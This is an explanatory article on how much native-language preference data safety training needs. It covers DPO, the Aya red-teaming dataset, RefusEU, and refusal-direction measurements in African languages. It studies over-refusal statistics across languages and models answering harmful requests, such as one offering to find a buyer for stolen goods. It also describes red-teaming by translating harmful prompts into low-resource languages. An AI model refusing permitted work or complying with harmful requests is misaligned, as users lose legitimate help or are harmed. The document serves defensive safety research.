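# Native-language preference data for safety training: how much is needed and what collecting it involves

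## What safety preference data is and why its language matters

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text from large amounts of writing. After pretraining alone, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a scam. Developers therefore train it further, and the part of this training that teaches it to decline harmful requests or handle them carefully is called safety tuning. One of the main inputs to safety tuning is safety preference data, which consists of requests, candidate answers, and judgements about which answer is better. Most published data of this kind is in English, but people use the resulting models in many other languages. Whether that matters for a given language depends partly on what the data does during training.

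### From a red-team prompt to a trained model

Collection starts with red-team prompts, which are requests written to draw a harmful answer from a model. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large collection at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to talk an AI assistant into behaving badly. After each turn, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. Each pick yields a preference pair, which is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. The researchers released 38,961 of the workers' attacks.

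Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful" for the workers because they considered the concept too complex and subjective. Each worker decided what it meant, so the pairs record what one particular group of people found worse. That group was small, since about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

One way developers can use such material is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce chosen example answers, such as a polite refusal. SFT needs a prompt and a good answer but no comparison between answers.

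The older way of using comparisons is to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. For a prompt $x$ with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, training minimizes the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the better answer scores well above the worse one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving far from the version it started from. One reason for the penalty, according to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is that the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on. A reward model trained only on comparisons of English answers is presumably less accurate on answers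 in Twi, a language of Ghana, though how much less would have to be measured.

The method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, direct preference optimization (DPO), does away with the separate reward model. For any reward function there is an exact formula for the language model that best trades reward against the penalty. Rearranging the formula gives the reward of an answer in terms of how far the model's probability for that answer has moved, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains goes straight into the reward-model loss:

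$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{q(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{q(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $q(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the model after SFT. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference. Training minimises the average loss over all the pairs.

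Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-ratio for the better answer is +2 and the log-ratio for the worse answer is −1. The model then gives the better answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference gives it, and the worse answer about 0.37 times. The scaled margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The logistic function turns 0.3 into about 0.574, and the negative natural logarithm of that is a loss of about 0.55. At the start of training, when the model and the reference are identical, the margin is 0 and the loss is about 0.69, so the model has made some progress on this pair. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be about 0.85, and the pair would also have a stronger effect on the model's update, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly.

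DPO is popular largely because it is simple. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with much less implementation work than reinforcement learning and with more stable training, which counts for a small team working on one language. (Some related methods drop the pairs too and learn from single answers marked good or bad.)

Language enters the formula through the three texts $x$, $y_w$ and $y_l$, and through the choice of which answer is labelled $y_w$. These can have different origins. For example, Google Translate might translate a prompt from English, a model might write two answers, and a Hausa speaker might choose between them. The calculation is the same as if Hausa speakers had done everything. "Hausa preference data" can therefore mean prompts or judgements from native speakers, translated text, synthetic data (the output of a model), or a mixture, so a buyer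 or builder has to ask which.

### One prompt in four versions

For example, a landlord's request for help deceiving a tenant might appear in a Korean dataset in any of the forms below, with the Korean glossed in English.

| Version | The request |
|---|---|
| English original | How do I stop Emily noticing the damp until she has paid her security deposit? |
| Translation | The same sentence in Korean, still with Emily and her security deposit |
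| Localised | How do I stop Ji-woo noticing the damp until she has paid her *jeonse*? |
| Native-written | How do I keep a tenant from hearing about the loans on my building until I have her *jeonse*? |

*Jeonse* is a Korean arrangement in which the tenant hands over a large lump sum as a housing deposit. The localised version has a Korean name and a Korean institution, but it is still about damp because an English speaker thought of it. A Korean writing from scratch may think first of the lump sum, and of other lenders with a prior claim on the building. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for ten countries, uses *jeonse* fraud as its example of a harm that nobody would find by translating generic English prompts. A model with web search drafted the benchmark's prompts and two native speakers per country chose among the drafts, so these prompts are not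 native-written either.

Localisation can be done by people or by a model. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, machine-translated English prompts into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then rewrote them to fit local usage. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, used a model to localise data for a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Their pipeline changed names, places, idioms, festivals, food and clothing in the English text before translating it. They report that the localising model sometimes returned a text unchanged or with only superficial edits. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, object more fundamentally that replacing an American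 Social Security number with an Aadhaar number, its Indian counterpart, leaves the underlying list of harms as Western as before.

In other cases the prompt translates well, but the judge needs local knowledge. A request for thank-you gift ideas for a host in Lyon means the same in any language. An answer that recommends chrysanthemums looks fine to many readers, but in France, as Choi and colleagues point out, the flowers signify death. A French judge would mark that answer as worse, while a judge elsewhere might well prefer it. Researchers call this local harm, which can be understood only with knowledge of a particular community, as opposed to global harm, which people recognise almost anywhere. The Aya red-teaming dataset labels every prompt as one or the other.

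### Low-resource languages and the safety gap

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or annotated data, however many people speak it. Mustafa and Wu note, for example, that researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource although it has about 230 million native speakers. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) traces such mismatches to the history of who had access to technology, and reports that data is easily available for only around 1,500 of some 7,000 living languages. People who could write prompts for preference data are plentiful in Bengali but may be scarce in a language with a few thousand speakers.

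Studies in 2023 found that models that refused harmful requests in English often answered them in low-resource languages. Much of the early testing used translated prompts. For *All Languages Matter* (2023), for example, professional translators put existing test prompts into nine other languages, but the paper notes that the translated sentences might not represent harm in those cultures.

The gap has since come to vary widely between models. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models on 200 harmful requests, in the original English and in machine translations into 60 languages. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model answers harmfully. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the rate rose from 0% in English to 13.7% on the translations. For Qwen3.5-27B, it was at or below 0.5% in both. Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English,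 with a rate of 13.0% compared with 5.3% on the translations.

Somewhat surprisingly, seven of the eight models had lower average failure rates on the localised prompts than on the translated ones. But Neuwinger and colleagues localised prompts only where a local reference fitted, so the two averages cover different sets of prompts. They also report failures that only the localised versions exposed. A model did the localising, so the comparison cannot show what native writers would have found.

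A smaller check found a similar remaining gap between English and other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) in 375 trials across five other languages. Zero in 75 is compatible with a true English rate of up to about 4%, so the difference is probably real but not precisely measured. A small classifier labelled the answers, and no native speaker checked its labels.

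Oppong and colleagues looked for an explanation in the internal states of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They defined each model's "refusal direction" as the difference between its average internal state on harmful English prompts and on harmless ones. They then measured how much of that difference reappeared in the four African languages. It was under 10% in nearly every combination of model and language; the exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Literal and localised prompts produced almost the same internal signal, so the change of language seems to have mattered far more in these models than the localisation. However, a weak internal signal does not prove that the model would have given a harmful answer.

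Safety tuning can also cause over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without safety tuning on these borderline requests, in English and in translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. In most of the non-English cases, tuning reduced usefulness more than it did in English, and in a substantial share of them it also gave weaker protection. A team that counts only harmful answers would miss the loss of usefulness.

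### How much of the safety data is in English

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets released between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) were in English only. Ten were in Chinese only, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French each had one single-language dataset. The remaining 16 combined English with other languages. One of those 16 covers 106 languages through automatic translation from English. The other 143 datasets together cover 31 languages.

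The count overstates what is available for training, because most of the datasets exist to test models. Röttger and colleagues found only six that consist of good example conversations made specifically for training. The count also excludes companies' private data, which could look different.

Most research papers on language model safety also cover only English. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and discarded 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models. In 2020 there were six English-only papers and one that covered any other language. In 2024 there were 118 and 35. The gap has widened in absolute numbers, as Yong and colleagues note, but the English-only share of each year's papers has moved between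 73% and 86% with no clear trend.

The survey also found that researchers pay far less attention to languages other than English. English appeared about ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. Many smaller languages appeared only in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in a single paper, which covered about 30 languages. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never named the language they studied, whereas every paper on other languages did. Developers' reports show a similar gap. Of 24 top-ranked models with a published system report, 20 offered wide multilingual support, but only five had reports that described safety training and red-teaming in multiple languages.

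*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, names insufficient native-language preference data as one cause of weaker safety, alongside uneven pretraining, poor transfer of safety behaviour between languages, and a lack of culturally aware tests. A literature review cannot show how much each cause contributes, and the remedies differ. If a model was pretrained on so little Hausa that it barely follows a request in the language, a few thousand Hausa preference pairs may not be the first thing to buy.

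## Finding out whether a language needs its own data

A model that is unsafe in a language may not need training data in that language. Training in one language often changes a model's behaviour in others, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. If this effect is strong enough in Hausa or Latvian, English data is sufficient. Experiments since 2024 have found both strong and weak transfer, but they conflict less than their main results suggest, because they measured different things and the models' knowledge of the languages tested varied widely.

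### Evidence that English data transfers

The strongest early result comes from *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024). Li and colleagues used DPO to train several models only on English data, which consisted of 24,576 prompts, each paired with one toxic and one non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models openings meant to provoke toxic text in 17 languages, sampled 25 continuations of each, and counted how often at least one was toxic. The average rate fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues think the larger models improved less because training updated under 2% of their parameters.

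A plausible reason for the transfer is that English DPO training seems to act on neurons in mGPT that many languages share. Of the model's 196,608 neurons, 36 both encoded toxic concepts and became active on the test prompts, and they did so in many languages. Manually reducing the activation of these neurons cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. English DPO training also made them less active in every language.

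The transfer was uneven, with toxicity falling least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four of the 17 languages with the least pretraining text. Li and colleagues could partly predict how much toxicity would fall with a test called bilingual sentence retrieval. The test takes a sentence in, say, Korean, finds the English sentence with the closest internal representation in the model, and checks whether it is the translation. Across languages, the correlation between retrieval accuracy and the drop in toxicity was 0.73.

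The models learned to continue a text without abuse, which is a different task from declining a request for help with a crime, so this result is not evidence about refusals. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies that found little transfer for refusals. Their toxicity classifier also covered only languages with a fair amount of data, so the 17-language average does not show how well the training would transfer to Twi.

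In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) studied how much preference data in other languages adds to English data. They started from Aya 23 8B, which had already been through pretraining and SFT in 23 languages but not preference training. They machine-translated their prompts from English. For each prompt, one model answered directly in the target language, while another answered in English and the researchers machine-translated its answer. A reward model then compared the two answers and rated the translated one worse 91% of the time, so the pairs also taught Aya to avoid text that reads like a translation.

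Dang and colleagues held the total at 50,000 pairs and varied the number of languages. A language model acting as judge then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. In languages absent from the preference data, the model trained with reinforcement learning on English alone won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 39.3%, with the rest tied. After training on five languages, it won 54.9% and lost 35.5%. DPO transferred much less to these languages. The model won 42.9% and lost 40.9% after English-only training, and did little better with five languages. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and a reward model scores them, whereas DPO uses fixed pairs. Dang and colleagues suggest that the new answers help the model generalise.

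These results are about general answer quality, not safety, and the test prompts avoided cultural references. The "unseen" languages were missing only from the preference stage, since Aya 23 had already been trained on all of them. Low-resource communities usually face a harder case, in which the model has had little training in their language.

### Where training in the language itself did little

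In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied refusals. They machine-translated harmful English requests, gave them to GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and had GPT-4 sort them into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. In nine high-resource languages, at most 2% of the relevant answers were harmful. In nine low-resource languages, the figure was between 25% and 38%, and GPT-4 often gave irrelevant answers.

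That version of GPT-4 is long out of date, but the training experiment in the same paper is still useful. The researchers machine-translated an English preference dataset into nine other languages, then trained the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety tuning, on balanced amounts of data from all ten. Five of the languages were high-resource and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). The table shows the share of relevant answers that were harmful.

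| Llama 2 7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After SFT | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |

Leaving out the irrelevant answers makes the low-resource result look better than it was. In those languages, 24.8% of answers were relevant before training and 28.2% after SFT. Multiplying the share of answers that were relevant by the share of relevant answers that were harmful gives a rough attack success rate over all prompts, which is about 20% both before and after. In the high-resource languages, the same calculation gives a fall from about 26% to about 22%.

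Reinforcement learning gave worse results than SFT alone, probably because of the reward model. The reward model picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. It was trained on translated comparisons in those low-resource languages, so having data in a language was not enough to make it work there.

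Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is how little text in these languages the model saw in pretraining. Lemofouet and colleagues report in their review that most studies of weak transfer give the same explanation. But the direct evidence in Shen and colleagues' paper is weak. When they repeated SFT on a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages. If missing Igbo and Kamba text were the main problem, one would expect the low-resource languages to improve more.

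Bad translation could also explain much of the result. A fairly small translation model produced all the training data, and its Kamba may have been too poor for any model to learn much from. The study had no native-written data for comparison, so it cannot show whether the problem was the training data or the trained model's lack of ability in Kamba.

### RefusEU: one model size for, one against

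*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) compares different mixtures of languages within one dataset, RefusEU. The dataset covers six high-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six with fewer resources (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). Each language has 1,400 prompts for testing and 2,889 preference pairs for training, in which the better answer is always a refusal.

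They used DPO to train Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, starting from versions that others had already modified to stop them refusing requests. The table shows the average attack success rate after training on each mixture.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
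| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| High-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All twelve, balanced | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

Training on English data alone cut the 70B model's failure rate from 68.69% to 9.06% in languages that were not in the training data. The remaining failures were concentrated in a few languages, including Slovenian (19.80%) and Slovak (13.54%). Balanced training reduced those two rates to 1.47% and 0.71%. A team working on Slovenian would want more than English data for this model.

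It is less clear whether it would need Slovenian data in particular, because the balanced set is also twelve times as large as the English one. The high-resource mixture has six times as many pairs as the English set and no lower-resource language, and it still left a rate of 5.18%. Quantity therefore probably does not explain everything, but a run on 34,668 English pairs would be a much better test. Training may also have partly restored earlier refusal behavior, since Meta had safety-tuned both models before their refusals were removed. Teaching a model to refuse for the first time could take more data.

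For the 8B model, the order reverses in the lower-resource languages, with 3.29% after English-only training and 5.98% after balanced training. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that balanced training was best for both sizes, but their figures show otherwise. One likely reason for the reversal is that the English-trained model often stopped answering in the user's language, and a refusal in the wrong language still counts as safe. It replied in the prompt's language only 47.3% of the time, compared with 70.3% after balanced training and nearly 100% for the 70B model.

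English-only training also made the small model less useful in general. An LLM judge rated the correctness of its responses to ordinary tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the lower-resource languages, the model scored 1.14 after English-only training, 1.71 after balanced training and 2.05 before either. A model that can barely rephrase a sentence in Latvian is also unlikely to give useful instructions for insurance fraud in that language.

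But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the run without English answered in the prompt's language about as often as the balanced run and scored about as badly on correctness, yet had half the attack success rate. Each mixture appears to have been run only once, so some of the differences between the 8B results may be due to chance.

The single-language runs on the 8B model are the paper's fairest comparison because each used the same number of pairs. For four of the six lower-resource languages (Polish, Slovak, Lithuanian and Latvian), training on English pairs gave a lower attack success rate than training on pairs in the language itself. Only Czech and Slovenian did better with their own data. In Latvian, the rates were 6.16% after English training and 8.07% after Latvian training. Both models answered in Latvian about half the time, so language switching does not explain this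 difference, but the quality of the pairs might. When a researcher checked 100 pairs per language, the supposedly harmful answer was actually dangerous in 93 of the English pairs but only 63 of the Latvian ones.

Models wrote all the prompts and answers in RefusEU, working from crime categories and attack styles that the researchers had machine-translated from Polish. The dataset can therefore be used to test whether the language of the training data matters, but not whether native authorship does. The test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, which probably inflates the results for every mixture.

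### Whether languages share a refusal mechanism

All twelve RefusEU languages are European, and even Latvian has far more digital text than Twi. For African languages, the closest evidence is LoDNA, the dataset Oppong and colleagues built for their measurements in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

The English originals came from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of requests that a model should decline. Native speakers, all co-authors on the paper, corrected the machine translations in the first stage and localised them in the second. They worked from a shared guideline, reviewed each other's versions and settled disagreements by discussion. For Twi they also adapted some prompts from an English collection that community members had contributed.

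Each harmful request therefore has a literal and a localised version, although the two can be very close. In one Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, the only change was from *bandia* to *feki*, which both mean "fake". This may be one reason localisation made so little difference to the internal signal.

The measurement itself is simple. Let $r_{en}$ be the model's refusal direction in English (harmful average minus harmless average), and let $r_{\ell}$ be the same difference in another language. The share of the English refusal signal that survives in that language is

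$$\text{retained} = 100 \times \frac{r_{\ell} \cdot r_{en}}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}}$$

A value of 100% means that harm moves the model's state as far along the English direction as it does in English. Zero means no movement along that direction, and a negative value means movement the opposite way. Oppong and colleagues report it for three models, and these are the results for the literal prompts:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
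|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |

Swahili has an unusually high value in Llama but a negative value in the other two models. The high value is therefore due to something about Llama, perhaps its pretraining data, rather than Swahili itself.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) appears to contradict all this. The researchers took the refusal direction from English and tested whether interfering with it changed how models responded to harmful prompts in other languages, then repeated the test with directions from three other languages. Lemofouet and colleagues summarise the result as a shared refusal direction across safety-aligned languages.

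*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), which follows the same procedure, counts a language as "safety-aligned" if the model rarely complies with harmful prompts in it and usually refuses them. The claim therefore covers only languages in which the model already refuses. Small models seldom refuse in Twi, so a weak signal there doesn't rule out a shared mechanism among languages where refusal works.

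If a common mechanism exists, training in a new language may only have to connect that language to it, which could take fairly little data. Training could take much more data if the model needs a separate mechanism for Twi. Neither study trained a model to test this.

### Why the internal signal is not enough

A low retained share can mislead in several ways. For example, the model may distinguish harmful from harmless requests along a different direction in Twi than in English. If the English difference were (4, 0) and the Twi difference were (0.4, 3), the retained share would be only 10%, yet the model would separate harmful from harmless requests in Twi about three quarters as strongly as in English.

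The difference may also reflect topic and style, not only harm, because the harmless prompts came from different datasets in different languages. The Twi prompts, for instance, came from parallel English and Twi text, and the Hausa prompts from a collection of instructions. Oppong and colleagues also warn that the models split Amharic into so many small fragments that this may distort the measurement.

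A model that doesn't refuse a request may also fail to produce anything useful. Native speakers who read the outputs found prompts copied back, endless repetition and invented Bible verses in Twi. Qwen2.5 answered one Twi request with a French message that the question seemed to be in Wolof. Even a fluent reply can be hard to classify. In one Swahili answer, Mistral offered to find a buyer for stolen goods. The paper presents this as the model understanding the request and complying, but the reviewer's note on the same answer records only a limited understanding.

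Oppong and colleagues tried to connect the signal to behaviour by calculating how likely the models were to answer a harmful prompt with any of a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent. The average was about 1% for both literal and localised prompts. That is very low, but the list misses refusals worded differently, and the figure is hard to judge without a matching one for English prompts.

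Ranking the languages by refusal probability also does not match the internal signal. Hausa kept almost none of the English direction but had the highest refusal probability, at 3.57%, while Twi kept more of it and had a probability of 0.23%. All of these models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the RefusEU results show how much can change with model size. The internal measure is a good reason to test a model's answers in Hausa, but it is not enough to establish how the model will respond.

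### A test to run before collecting data

A team can use a small test, but not these experiments, to find out whether its own model needs data in its own language. The test must use the exact system that people will use, including its instructions and any guard model. The team needs to repeat it after each round of training, even when the training data is harmless. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on harmless data in a new language weakened a model's refusals.

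A reasonable start is about a hundred harmful English requests, translated by machine and corrected by two native speakers, as in the first stage of LoDNA. The test should also include the English originals so that the team can measure the gap between the two languages. The same speakers should then write a few dozen requests from scratch about harms that people in their community would recognise. The test also needs harmless requests that look harmful, to measure over-refusal, and some ordinary requests, to check whether the model can use the language at all. A set of this size can reveal a gap like the one in Slovenian, but not the difference between 1% and 3%.

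Native speakers should read the answers. Oppong and colleagues consider LLM judges unreliable in these languages, and translating garbled text back into English can hide the garbling. For each harmful request, the reader marks the answer as harmful, safe, or off-topic or unintelligible. The last category has to stay separate. For example, a model given 100 harmful Hausa prompts might produce 20 harmful answers, 50 refusals and 30 off-topic or unintelligible answers. A better model might produce 30 harmful answers, 65 refusals and 5 off-topic or unintelligible answers. The attack success rate rises from 20% to 30%, but mostly because more of the answers make sense. Among the answers that make sense, the harmful share rises only from 29% to 32%.

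The reader should also note which language the answer is in. When Krasnodębska and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on RefusEU, attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time in every language, but the model nearly always refused with the same English sentence, which is safe but of little use to someone who reads only Lithuanian.

The results point to different remedies:

| Result of the test | What to do |
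|---|---|
| Few harmful answers in either language, including on the native-written prompts | Collect no training data for now |
| Many harmful answers in English too | Improve the general safety tuning first |
| Many unintelligible answers, even to ordinary requests | Choose a model that knows the language better, or continue its pretraining |
| Clear answers to translated harmful requests that the model refuses in English | Try cheaper data first, then test again |
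| Refusals of translated requests, but harmful answers to native-written ones | Collect native-written prompts and native judgements |
| Refusals of many harmless requests | Collect harmless prompts, with native speakers judging the answers |

A team is most likely to overspend in the case described in the fourth row. In RefusEU, machine-written pairs were enough to bring the 70B model below 1% on average in the lower-resource languages, at least on machine-written tests. It therefore makes sense to train first on English or machine-written pairs, perhaps adding a related language. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that training on Polish carried over fairly well to Czech, and the same was true of Spanish and Portuguese. Native speakers are the scarcest resource in most of these projects, so at this stage their time is better spent checking the test than writing thousands of ordinary refusal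 examples.

Teams with access to the model's internal states can also run the sentence-retrieval check from Li and colleagues, who used only 200 translated pairs. A poor score suggests that English data will transfer badly. They validated the check on toxicity, not refusals, so it is better for deciding what to try first than for ruling anything out.

The case for native data is strongest in the fifth row, where the model understands the language and refuses familiar harms in it but misses the ones that local people thought of. More translated prompts are unlikely to help much, because the English set never included those harms. How many such failures justify a collection effort depends on how harmful they are. Two answers that help someone defraud tenants may matter more than ten rude jokes, and people from the community are best placed to judge that.

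## The Aya red-teaming dataset from collection to trained model

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that ran from paying native speakers for harmful prompts to training a model. Researchers at the AI company Cohere and its research lab called the prompts the Aya red-teaming dataset. They used some of them to train an early version of Aya 23 8B, the multilingual model from Dang and colleagues' experiments. That model and GPT-4, which judged most of the answers, are both long out of date, so the failure rates are no guide to current models. The comparisons between kinds of training remain more useful. The project also shows clearly which steps native speakers carried out and which steps the researchers left to models.

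### How native speakers wrote the prompts

Cohere paid native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 prompts in each. The instructions told them that the prompts would help to evaluate a new multilingual model. Each writer received a category of harm and filled in a form:

1. Choose the language and the dialect.
2. Write a harmful prompt in the script or scripts that people commonly use for the language.
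3. Translate it into English twice, once for the message and once for the literal meaning, without Google Translate.
4. Tick every category of harm that applies.
5. Mark the prompt as harmful everywhere or only in specific cultures.

The instructions also called for variety and prohibited copying from other texts. As far as the instructions show, the Aya writers never saw a model's answer, so they could not tell whether an attempt had worked. Anthropic's crowdworkers could, because they attacked a live assistant. The Aya dataset is therefore a collection of requests that native speakers consider harmful, whether or not they would succeed as attacks.

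Aakanksha and colleagues chose the nine categories, which include hate speech, self-harm, harassment, profanity and violence. They acknowledge that the list is incomplete. It does not cover fraud, for example, so a request for help with a *jeonse* scam would not clearly fit any category. A team that wants to learn which harms worry a community should probably let some writers work without a list.

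| Language | Prompts | Global | Local | Local share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 1,009 | 512 | 497 | 49% |
| French | 813 | 450 | 363 | 45% |
| English | 987 | 569 | 418 | 42% |
| Spanish | 782 | 510 | 272 | 35% |
| Hindi | 915 | 608 | 307 | 34% |
| Russian | 1,007 | 747 | 260 | 26% |
| Serbian | 1,006 | 764 | 242 | 24% |
| Arabic | 900 | 730 | 170 | 19% |
| Total | 7,419 | 4,890 | 2,529 | 34% |

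The last column depends on what the writers chose to write about and how they labeled it, so it doesn't measure how much harm is local in each culture. Many writers found the global/local question hard, and the instructions include a warning that many submissions had answered it incorrectly.

The worked examples in the instructions may not have clarified what counts as "local". One is a Punjabi question about the best way to consume marijuana, which counts as local because many countries allow the drug. Another is a Persian mother's question about how her "little monkey" can grow up healthy, which counts as local because the phrase is affectionate in some languages but very offensive in Persian. The first example is about law and the second about vocabulary, so a writer could easily accept one as local and not the other.

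The Hindi prompts arrived in Latin script, which is how many people type Hindi on a phone. For all experiments, the researchers used Google Translate to convert them to Devanagari, Hindi's own script. This made the prompts uniform, but it means the Hindi results do not measure how the model handles Hindi as the writers typed it.

### From seed prompts to preference pairs

The prompts had no answers, and Aakanksha and colleagues considered 7,419 of them too few for SFT. They therefore picked 100 seed prompts per language, 50 global and 50 local, and had Command R+, a larger Cohere model, rephrase them and write alternatives. The resulting safety set has 5,457 examples.

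The training experiments covered only English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic, because Aya 23 did not support Serbian or Filipino. They did not use the 2,015 native-written prompts in those two languages. If the researchers drew seeds only from the other six languages, they generated the whole safety set from 600 native-written prompts, at about nine examples per seed.

Command R+ and Aya 23 35B, a larger version of the model being trained, then each answered every prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer.

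| Part of the project | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|
| Seed prompts | Native speakers |
| Training prompts | Command R+, from the seeds |
| Both answers in each pair | Command R+ and Aya 23 35B |
| Choice of the better answer | GPT-4 |
| Test prompts | Native speakers, or machine translation from English |
| Ratings of the test answers | GPT-4, with native speakers rating a sample |

So the native speakers supplied the ideas behind the training prompts but none of the preferences. The project provides evidence about native-written seeds, but not about what native judgements would add. It also has no matching run on translated English seeds, so it does not show how much difference it made that native speakers wrote the seeds.

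The answer GPT-4 chose was not necessarily safe. If both models gave harmful advice, the chosen answer was only the less harmful of the two.

The researchers combined the safety set with ordinary requests so that the model would stay useful. They machine-translated 10,000 examples from an English preference dataset. For each translated request, GPT-4 compared the translated answer with a new one that Command R+ wrote in the target language. GPT-4 judged the new answer better between 64% and 80% of the time in Arabic, French, Spanish and Russian, but only 43% of the time in Hindi. Command R+ may have been weaker in Hindi, in which case the Hindi safety prompts it wrote could be weaker too.

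The team then trained on three mixtures: 60,000 examples with no safety data, 35,457 with about 15% safety data, and 5,457 with only safety data. They regarded the 15% mixture as the realistic one, and the figures below come from it unless stated otherwise.

### What the training achieved

For the main test, the researchers translated the native-written English prompts into the other five languages, so that each model received the same requests in every language. GPT-4 labelled each answer as harmful or not. The researchers also checked general usefulness by having GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers to 200 ordinary requests with those of the base model, Aya 23 before this training.

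| Training | Harmful answers | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.3% | |
| SFT on randomly chosen answers | 21.0% | 58.8% |
| SFT on preferred answers | 13.6% | 67.4% |
| DPO without the SFT stage | 22.4% | 48.0% |
| DPO after SFT on preferred answers | 14.2% | 71.0% |

SFT on the preferred answers cut harmful answers by 56.6%, and DPO after SFT cut them by 54.7%. Training on a random answer from each pair, ignoring GPT-4's choice, alone cut the rate from 31.3% to 21.0% (second row). Using the preferred answers removed another 7.4 points, so more than half of the drop did not depend on preference judgements. Much of it probably came from copying two models that already handled harmful requests better than the base model did.

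DPO after SFT made the model more useful on ordinary requests but no safer than SFT alone. On this evidence, a small team could get most of the safety benefit from good example answers and collect preference pairs later.

DPO has done better in more recent work. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several newer models with SFT and then DPO, and tested them on the Aya red-teaming prompts, among other tests. In each of the five main comparisons, DPO lowered the Aya failure rate further, for example from 1.1% to 0.1% for the instruction-tuned version of Apertus 8B. They built their pairs from the fine-tuned model's own answers, whereas Aakanksha and colleagues took both answers from other models. That may be why DPO helped more, although the models and training settings also differed.

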